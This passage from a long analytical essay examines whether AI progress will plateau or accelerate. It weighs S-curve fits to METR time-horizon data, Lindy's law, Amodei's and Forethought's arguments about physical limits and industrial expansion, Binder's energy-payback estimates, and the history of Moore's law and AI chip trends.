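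The choice of error measure affects how much each model counts. A 10% miss is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon and 12 seconds on a two-minute horizon, so after squaring, the first counts 3,600 times as much as the second. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models, while METR's method gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

This weighting hides a problem with the single S-curve. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls throughout, and by the inflection point it is half what it was at the start. But measured growth sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of horizons at about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. If horizons were doubling every 135 days at the inflection point, the S-curve must have started with a doubling time of about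 67 days, roughly a third of the historical figure.

Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and do not present their own results as a firm forecast. They say their purpose was to show how fragile existing forecasts are. The small data set supports that point, but it makes their own inflection date just as fragile.

### Whether the plateau came

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be above four and a half hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

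These later figures are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, slightly changing what the horizon measures. But the miss is large, and people who expected rapid growth also guessed too low. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March considered that much too conservative.

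The product of S-curves is harder to test because it matched METR's exponential until July 2026, and by then METR had too few tasks that the newest models failed. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from a wider set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended, and add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially more than four months after the two forecasts diverged. So the predicted plateau had not come by then, at least for tasks that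 a computer can mark.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Poor results on a new kind of task do not show a plateau, because an ability that is just starting to grow would produce the same results. METR will need to repeat these tests on later models to identify flattening.

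Data on how AI companies use their own models pose a separate challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projected METR horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, at 80% success, with internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam infers the projection from a general index of AI ability because METR had not measured the horizon directly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The gap is good evidence that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real research. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' curves imply. This slower growth supports the S-curve objection better than the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, though four months of data from one company cannot establish where the ceiling is.

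It is also unclear what a bend in the chart would mean. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the chart.

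Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why even longer tasks should keep to the same scale. If tasks of several weeks turn out to be unusually hard for their length, horizons could level off while the underlying ability kept improving, and if they are unusually easy, horizons could rise sharply without much change in ability.

### The record of premature plateaus

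The writer Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to forecasters' habit of expecting this to happen right when they are making their forecast.

The essay gives two earlier examples. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon steady, but in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. Alexander acknowledges that South Korea's birth rate may finally have steadied.

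The solar example is a less direct test than it looks, because the agency bases its scenarios on government policies and does not offer them as forecasts. Alexander also picked his examples because they failed, so they show that people often call plateaus too early, but not how often. A fair count would include successes, such as Modis's AIDS forecast, and cases where people extended a trend too far. Von Foerster's formula for world population did this, as did an exponential Modis describes, which was fitted to the great milestones in the history of the universe and predicted a new one every six days by 2022.

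Alexander recommends applying Lindy's law to trends that nobody understands, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the rule predicts about seven more. Alexander puts the chance that the trend lasts less than two more years at 22%.

The figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime. For a seven-year-old trend to end within two years, its whole life must be shorter than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it has already passed. The chance of that is

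1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible date, and nine years of progress would lower the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. But someone who agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024 would count only about 1.7 years by May 2026, which gives a chance of 1 − 1.7/3.7, or 54%. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about which start date is right, and the rule can't be used to settle that.

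The result also depends on what "about as long again" means. The calculation above treats seven more years as the median, so the trend is equally likely to last more or less than that. Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" as long as it already has. If that average is the mean, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, under the same family of probability distributions (Pareto distributions).

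The present is also not a random moment in the trend, because people write about a trend when it has become spectacular, which may tend to happen late in its life. And the rule predicts how many years a trend will last, whereas a ceiling limits the level it can reach. Seven more years of doubling every seven months would multiply time horizons by about 4,000, and doubling every four months would multiply them by about two million. Anyone who knows something about the cost of such growth has reason to depart from the rule.

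Alexander intends the rule only for cases of real ignorance and says that understanding the process is better. The rule is useful mainly as a challenge to critics who expect AI progress to flatten soon. They should either explain what will stop it or say why an unexplained trend should end now.

### What a sound S-curve forecast needs

Epidemics show how such a forecast can work. Suppose that everyone in a town of 10,000 will eventually catch a new disease, and that the number infected so far has been doubling every three days. When 100 people have caught it, the S-curve is only 1% below its exponential, so a forecaster can't usefully estimate the ceiling from the case numbers alone. But the forecaster knows that the spread will slow because infected people will meet fewer and fewer others who can still catch the disease, and that the ceiling is the town's population. The inflection point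 will therefore come at 5,000 cases, about 20 days after the 100th.

Such a forecast rests on a known mechanism and a limit measured separately from the curve. Physical technologies sometimes have both. Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have worked out where a given type of jet engine would reach its top speed, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type. The second limit comes from demand, and Modis similarly expects growth in computing to stop far below the physical maximum because people will no longer want more.

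Ge and colleagues name a mechanism for flattening in AI, the rising cost of larger models, but they infer the ceiling from the shape of the curve. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough will follow. A stronger forecast would estimate how much more computing power, data and money developers can obtain, and how much each increase improves the models.

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion have also tried to build such models, and theirs are not stable either. At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that after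 this single estimate, all the group's forecasters thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027.

Estimates of the limit are scarce and rough. Forethought's estimate that software could improve a trillionfold before reaching physical limits is one of the few not based on fitting a curve. That would allow about forty doublings, compared with about three for Modis's factor of ten.

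## The case that advanced AI would still speed up technology greatly

Most people who expect a large acceleration accept that experiments take time. But they think a shortage of good researchers causes more of today's delay than critics think, and that AI could eventually also supply the equipment that experiments lack.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's replies to Sandberg

The futurist Anders Sandberg left a workshop struck by how confident some people were about the speed of recursive self-improvement. On an email list, he asked what would limit it most and suggested seven candidates: economic growth, investment, gathering information by experiment, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel replied to all seven in 2011.

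By an explosion they meant only AI going from human level to perhaps a hundred or a thousand times that, and they argued that much of the gain could come from speed alone. Brain cells signal so slowly that electronics could do the same job about a thousand times faster before bandwidth or the speed of light became a limit. If software proved too complex for AI to improve, AI could design faster chips instead. Scarce hardware would limit the number of copies at first, but the copies would multiply as costs fell. Any convincing prototype would attract plenty of money, since no government would want a rival to get there first.

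Experiments are harder to dismiss as a limit, because developing faster chips requires laboratory research. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that some experiments may be slow only because of the experimenter's limited ability. A cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a few very small, quick tests instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. They admit that nobody can know in advance how often this would work.

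Loosemore and Goertzel put more weight on today's shortage of skilled scientists. They argue that if laboratories had twice as many, some would surely find faster ways to run experiments. Experiments therefore cannot already be as fast as physically possible, unless science happened to run out of talent and reach the physical limit at the same time. They add that companies complain about researchers being scarce and expensive, not about physical processes being too slow.

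This is a good argument that experiments could run faster than they do now. It doesn't show whether they could run twice as fast or a thousand times as fast, and speeding up science a thousandfold would require something near the larger figure. Companies' complaints are also weak evidence, since people rarely complain about things they have no hope of changing.

### Amodei and the marginal returns to intelligence

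Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* starts from the limits instead. It imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can direct laboratory robots and staff. Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. Amodei asks this about intelligence and calls the answer its "marginal returns". More intelligence adds little when a field has run out of something else it needs, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

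Amodei's list of what might run out has five entries:

- The speed of the outside world, including the pace of living cells and animals.
- Data, which particle physicists lack.
- Complexity, because even a vastly better computer could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints, such as the law on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- The laws of physics.

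Kelly had raised the first two limits sixteen years earlier, but Amodei disagrees with him about how long such limits last. Amodei argues that, given time, intelligence can design a cell experiment that replaces an animal one, build a bigger particle accelerator, or reduce the need for a trial. In his view, only the laws of physics are absolute limits.

Amodei argues that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years by making major discoveries at least ten times as often. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of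 the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

The later history of CRISPR is less encouraging. Scientists turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment that used it in late 2023. If somebody had seen the possibility in 1987 and everything afterwards had taken just as long, the treatment would have arrived after 11 years instead of 36, which is only about 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speedup would also require faster development and testing.

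Amodei thinks this is possible because trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects, and AI could find more effective ones. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting so small a benefit takes a huge trial. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei considers about a year from start to finish realistic for drugs that work very well. But a stronger effect shortens a trial less when the benefit takes years to appear. Amodei accepts this for ageing, and notes that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade, but that nobody would be able to confirm it by then.

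Some of the delay in laboratories comes from thinking and organising. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the two institutes are using AI agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch a project out for years.

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in one year, yet open to it advancing 1,000 years in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent because experiments take a fixed amount of time. If a discovery takes three successive rounds of experiments lasting six months each, no team can finish one within a year, however many teams are trying. Over ten years, thousands of teams could each finish several.

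### A middle position, and how Amodei has restated it

The essay rejects both the view that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little because data and society limit the pace of progress. It also relies less on recursive self-improvement than most such forecasts. Amodei expects it to happen, but thinks that beyond some point a still smarter AI would face the same outside limits, so his forecast for biology doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

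Amodei made the same argument in a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described a "middle world" in which change is extremely fast but not instant. He thought the economy might grow by 10 to 20% a year, and ruled out 300%. Someone still has to discover each cure, manufacture it and get it approved by regulators, and even then it may not reach everyone. Health workers are still trying to eradicate polio, decades after the vaccine was developed.

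Recent public versions of this claim have fewer qualifications. In September 2026 Amodei repeated the range of five to ten years for curing most diseases (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November he told investors in Anthropic's share offering that major diseases could be "relics of the past" within a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and several doctors called this impossible. Pharmaceutical executives answered that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approvals (Shrivastav, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*).

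The original forecast is easier to defend because its period begins only when AI of the imagined kind exists, whereas a decade counted from a share offering begins at once. Making a disease a thing of the past also takes more than inventing a cure, as Amodei's own example of polio shows.

### Three feedback loops

Amodei says little about how quickly AI could add to the world's stock of chips and laboratories. Forethought addresses this by describing three loops, in which AI can improve software, improve chip technology and produce more chips. It expects AI to take over the work in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies already hold records of how their own staff do it. Chip research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML needs physical experiments, and much of the know-how passes from one specialist to another. Chip production needs robots that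 can do everything from mining to running a factory.

The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. Each percentage is the chance that progress would accelerate if that loop and all the ones above it were running. The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute before it reached physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
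| Software | About 3 months, to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | 75% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | A hundred thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The 50% for software reflects an estimate that doubling the thinking put into it yields about 1.2 doublings of output. That is just over the threshold of one, but the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Chips have a stronger record, with computing power per dollar doubling about five times for each doubling of research effort. But that effort included equipment as well as thinking, so more thinking alone would achieve less.

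Forethought describes three ways AI progress could go. If software and chip research can't accelerate on their own, AI keeps improving at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots start building chip factories, and then improves faster. Or software might improve a thousandfold and then stall, leaving the world with superhuman AI that has to wait for industry to catch up. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making before software progress slows.

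On this account, slow physical work is much more likely to delay the acceleration than to prevent it. However, the percentages are judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow the process.

### The industrial explosion

Building much more equipment would help where experiments are waiting for it, although it would not shorten steps that must happen in sequence. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) concedes that some technologies may not speed up until this expansion has begun, because they lack the physical infrastructure for experiments. It divides the expansion into three stages.

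At first, AI would direct human workers, coaching each one through cameras and earpieces. Its planning would also bring ordinary firms closer to the best ones. Forethought estimates that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, together raising output to roughly ten times today's level.

Then robots take over and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates the time to the first doubling in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, whose buildings and machines are worth about twice the value they add each year. If all of that output went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and smarter management might cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night. It might do $240,000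 of work a year, and so pay for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human thinking shortens it to about one. The note's appendix gives a looser estimate of "a few years". By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

Experience should then make robots cheaper to build. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the number starts out doubling once a year, then nine doublings (a 512-fold increase) would take five and a quarter years, instead of nine years at a constant rate.

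In the last stage, very small machines build things atom by atom, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complicated physical things can copy themselves quickly, but these animals can't also make other complex products, such as microscopes. A doubling time of days or weeks is therefore an upper bound on speed and a poor guide to what engineers will achieve.

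### Binder's estimates for the economy and for solar power

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates the growth of an automated economy in much more detail, using official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. The calculation assumes that AI can do all human work, through robots where necessary, and that nobody invents anything else. If this economy reinvests everything it makes, its physical output doubles about once a year, or in less than two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and because extra factories are useless without people to staff them.

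The real economy would have to restructure first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Reinvesting only half of output gives a doubling every 20 months, and giving up fossil fuels at today's costs lengthens the doubling time towards two years.

If capable AI and robots already exist, none of this needs scientific progress, so slow experiments wouldn't prevent it. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not. Their finding somewhat supports Kelly's side, since it implies that the supply of machines matters more than the supply of ideas.

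Chips may be the weak point. In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a reader suggested that their long, complicated supply chain would hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital required, but had not investigated them in detail.

Binder then asks how much faster growth could be with better technology, beginning with energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* focuses on energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. A large solar plant today takes about a year, largely because its panels have to survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubles every few weeks doesn't need panels that last that long. Binder designs a thin plastic film that lasts one year, unrolls across the ground and connects to cheap iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The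 system has a payback time of 10.4 days.

Factories take energy to build as well, and the faster an economy grows, the less each factory has produced by the time the next one is needed. Binder captures this in an equation for the highest possible growth rate, g:

g × (T + g × S) = 1

T is the payback time if building factories took no resources, which is 10.4 days here. S measures the burden of the factories and is 154 when time is in days. The solution is g = 0.054, or growth of about 5.4% a day, which means a doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. It stays between about ten days and a month across four designs and with up to 12 days of transport between consecutive steps.

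This is the fastest growth that energy would allow an economy, and making robots or chips may well take longer. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts. Starting from the 18 terawatts the world uses now, capacity that doubled every 16 days would reach that level in 40 days. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and finding a design that doesn't need caesium.

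The estimate also allows for "decades of engineering advances" but doesn't cover how long AI would take to make them. Nobody yet produces the solar cells at scale. The batteries' catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours, and the obvious way to find out whether it lasts is to run it for the full year.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Binder's work is unusual in examining a specific technology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, criticises forecasters for failing to do the same. Its example is Cotra's prediction that a year or two after superhuman AIs start inventing things, they will probably have technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would produce far better AI very quickly.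 But the prediction also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to building such spacecraft, and hardly anyone has checked whether that is true.

Epoch AI proposes a procedure for checking:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they think and what machines they control.
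3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Binder's solar study is the only public example of the full approach that Epoch AI could think of, though related work exists. Economists have modelled the effect of AI on GDP, but even a hundredfold rise in GDP wouldn't show whether people can travel to the stars. Forethought relies on comparisons with fruit flies, which are weak evidence by themselves. Engineers have drawn up detailed plans for future technologies, including an interstellar probe that Sandberg studied with Stuart Armstrong, but those plans don't estimate how much sooner large numbers of AIs could carry them out.

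Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain to predict by citing early predictions that proved correct. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that it selected successful predictions.

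It is also hard to model an intelligence greater than our own. Epoch AI avoids this by modeling a billion AIs that are only as capable as the best human experts. If these AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the remaining question is what the extra intelligence would add.

That reply is persuasive, but the historical examples support only part of the procedure. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that a liquid-fuelled rocket could work, but it gave no reason to expect a 41-year wait. Epoch AI itself says that this kind of engineering is better at finding a plausible route than at giving a date. Settling a dispute about speed requires the date, or at least a list of the tests that must be done in sequence and how long each would take.

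## What Moore's law shows about growth and physical limits

People who expect AI to accelerate progress cite Moore's law as a doubling trend that lasted half a century despite many predictions of its end, while those who expect S-curves cite it as a trend that has slowed and partly stopped. Each side has a point, because the name covers several trends that behaved differently.

### What Moore predicted

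According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. Each point was the number of components (mostly transistors) on a chip that made each component cheapest to produce. Packaging makes up too much of the cost when a chip has fewer components, and manufacturers have to throw away too many defective chips when it has more. The cheapest number had been doubling every year, and Moore's forecast that it would rise from around 60 to 65,000 by 1975 came roughly true.

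In 1975 Moore lengthened his predicted doubling time to two years. Some of the early growth had come from packing components closer together, and hardly any wasted space remained. He was predicting a slowdown from a known cause, and the new figure stayed accurate for decades.

The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, another Intel executive, and refers to the speed of chips. Felten's post for CITP uses it to calculate 33 doublings in fifty years, or roughly a ten-billionfold improvement. Moore's two years would give 25 doublings, or about a 34-millionfold improvement, which is smaller by a factor of about 250.

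### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

For about thirty years, shrinking transistors improved nearly everything at once. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose that engineers make every dimension 30% smaller and lower the voltage by 30% too. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as often. So:

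- Area: 0.7 × 0.7 = about 0.5
- Power: 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = about 0.5

Under Dennard scaling, when transistors shrink enough for twice as many to fit on a chip, each works 1.4 times as fast and the chip gets no hotter.

Dennard scaling broke down because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that switches quickly at low voltage also leaks current when it is off. If the voltage stays the same, multiplying the capacitance by 0.7 and the switching frequency by 1/0.7 leaves the power per transistor unchanged, while its area still halves. Each generation would then give off twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. By the mid-2000s manufacturers had largely stopped raising clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its work.

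Clock speeds did flatten. They rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. At that pace they would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2020, but they levelled off at a few gigahertz. Transistor counts kept climbing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. That helps only with work that can run in parallel. The arithmetic in modern AI can, so the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI much less than ordinary programs.

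### One long exponential or one S-curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 but, as in the later reply to Modis, expected another technology to take over. The integrated circuit was already the fifth computing technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to come next. Kurzweil also plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and about every year by 2001.

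Modis fits a single S-curve to the number of transistors in Intel's processors, and the curve reaches its ceiling by the late 2020s. As evidence of slowing, Modis notes that the doubling time went from one year to 18 months and then to two years. But the 18-month figure referred to speed, so the doubling time for the number of components was revised only once, in 1975.

Shorter product cycles have been interpreted both as a sign of acceleration and as a sign that a technology is nearing its limits. Kurzweil, who sees acceleration, says the time between major technologies halves every decade. Modis says that small S-curves get shorter as the larger curve containing them nears its ceiling. He applied this to Microsoft Windows and estimated that the technology was 69 to 80% exhausted by 2012, because versions after Windows XP had lasted only about half as long as XP. Windows 10 then lasted longer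 than XP. Kurzweil's pattern has not held either. The integrated circuit dates from about 1958 and has now lasted 68 years, as long as the four earlier technologies combined, counting from the 1890 census machines.

A better test is to choose a measure of performance beforehand and see how much each step multiplies it. Each step past the midpoint of Modis's larger curve should add less than the last, whereas on Kurzweil's account the steps should keep multiplying performance by large factors and come faster.

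Both forecasts have been wrong so far. Modis expected transistor counts to grow at most eightfold after 2012. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise, although the doubling time had lengthened to nearly three years. Kurzweil's formula implies that the doubling time for computing per dollar would fall to about 11 months by 2025. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, which is longer than the one Kurzweil reported in 2001.

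Kurzweil also forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which the essay puts at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Epoch AI's figures imply that $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about a hundredth of that, counting operations on eight-bit numbers, or about a sixtieth adjusted for inflation. Nvidia's high profit margins explain only part of the gap.

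Growth went past Modis's ceiling, but it didn't speed up the way Kurzweil predicted. The claim that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits hasn't been properly tested yet, because AI chips are still made of silicon transistors.

### What each doubling cost

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at the effort behind the doublings. They start from an accounting identity:

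growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Transistor counts grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Had it stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have made transistor counts double about every six weeks by 2014.

Bloom and colleagues calculated the factor of 18 by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the pay of highly educated workers. People often quote the result as 18 times as many researchers, but it is not a headcount, and the spending includes laboratory equipment and materials. The result also depends on which spending counts as relevant. A narrow definition gives a factor of 8, a broad one gives 26, and Intel's spending alone gives 347. The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry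 because the company was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the total.

The US economy as a whole shows the same pattern as chips. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

So the steady exponential needed an exponential input. A simple formula that fits both trends is

growth rate = constant × S / A^0.194

where S is research effort and A is the number of transistors on a chip. Over those 43 years A grew about three millionfold, and three million to the power 0.194 is 18. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the same formula says that A would have grown only about 1,100-fold, and by 2014 it would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. Progress would have looked as if it were flattening, though the formula contains no ceiling at all.

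Research effort cannot outgrow the economy forever, so this supports the sceptics as long as people do the research. The conclusion changes if AI does it. Effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times, close to the five-to-one ratio that Forethought gives for computing power per dollar. If research effort grew in proportion to the chips available to run AI researchers, S would rise as fast as A, which is far more than enough to offset A^0.194. Growth would then accelerate, though later than it would if ideas did not get harder to find.

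The difficulty, as with Forethought's ratio, is that S includes equipment. AI could supply the extra effort cheaply if that effort went mostly on working out designs, but it would help less if the effort went on ever more elaborate machines for controlling layers a few atoms thick. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, makes the related argument that physical limits and rising costs operate together in Moore's law and are hard to disentangle.

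### Chip research as physical experiment

Much of it did go to machines. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, and that cost has historically doubled about every four years. One machine for printing the finest patterns costs $200 million to $400 million. A test wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers make chips, goes through roughly a thousand steps and takes about 12 to 14 weeks to finish. If each test has to wait for the result of the last, a team gets about four complete attempts a year, or eight in a two-year generation.

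Engineers get around some of this by testing a few steps at a time without finishing the chip, trying many variations on one wafer, and simulating what they can. But they eventually have to make complete chips to find out how many work.

Moore's law therefore counts against the strongest form of Kelly's objection, because a field that depends on slow, expensive physical tests improved exponentially for decades with humans doing the thinking. It also counts against the idea that technological progress accelerates itself. Chip designers were among the first to benefit from faster computers and used them heavily for design and simulation, yet the doubling time did not shrink over the decades in which better chips helped people design better chips.

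One reason may be that computers were only tools, and the number of skilled people still limited how fast the work could go. Another may be that the industry treated the doubling as a target. Chip companies, equipment makers and customers all planned around it, so a company that finished early would have had to wait for the rest of the supply chain. If so, the steady pace reflects that schedule rather than how fast chips could have improved.

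### AI chips in late 2026

The trend that matters most for AI today is how much computing power developers can buy, which depends on transistor density, chip design and money. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 processor, which went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as powerful as the company's P100 from 2016 but costs only 5.5 times as much.

| Measure | Growth from P100 to GB300 | Average doubling time |
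|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | about 5× | nearly 4 years |
| Transistors per processor | 14× | 2.4 years |
| Performance per dollar | 37× | 1.7 years |
| Performance per processor | about 200× | 1.2 years |

Density, the measure closest to Moore's law in its original sense, grew slowest. The transistor count grew faster because Nvidia joins two large pieces of silicon in the GB300 and sells them as one processor. Performance grew fastest, partly because Nvidia devoted much more of the chip to the kind of arithmetic that AI uses, and partly because the GB300 draws more than four times the power. Some of these gains will be hard to repeat, because there is a limit to how much of a chip can be devoted to AI arithmetic, just as there was a limit to how much wasted space Moore's engineers could remove.

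Buyers also spent more on chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, summed by year, show that spending on AI chips tripled from 2023 to 2024, to about $120 billion, while average performance per dollar rose only 23%. In 2025 spending rose 63%, to about $196 billion, and average performance per dollar rose 91%. The total computing power sold more than tripled each year, but the growth came mostly from higher spending in 2024 and mostly from better chips in 2025.

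The same data show that a temporary slowdown can look like a plateau. From early 2023 to mid-2024, the performance per dollar of AI chips grew only 6% a year. A curve fitted then could have suggested that the chips were levelling off. Soon afterwards, Nvidia's next generation arrived and performance per dollar began roughly doubling every year.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. There are also hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia's newest chips had barely started shipping by then.

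Growth in the total stock has slowed as well. In January Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its November estimate in *AI chips* was 2.6-fold over the latest year. This isn't separate evidence of flattening, because if yearly additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth must settle at that rate too.

The right measure of computing capacity depends on the job. Running AI agents requires fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI found that capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year by a measure that includes these needs. The number of chips is an even worse measure of capacity. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's AI chips by about 65%, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

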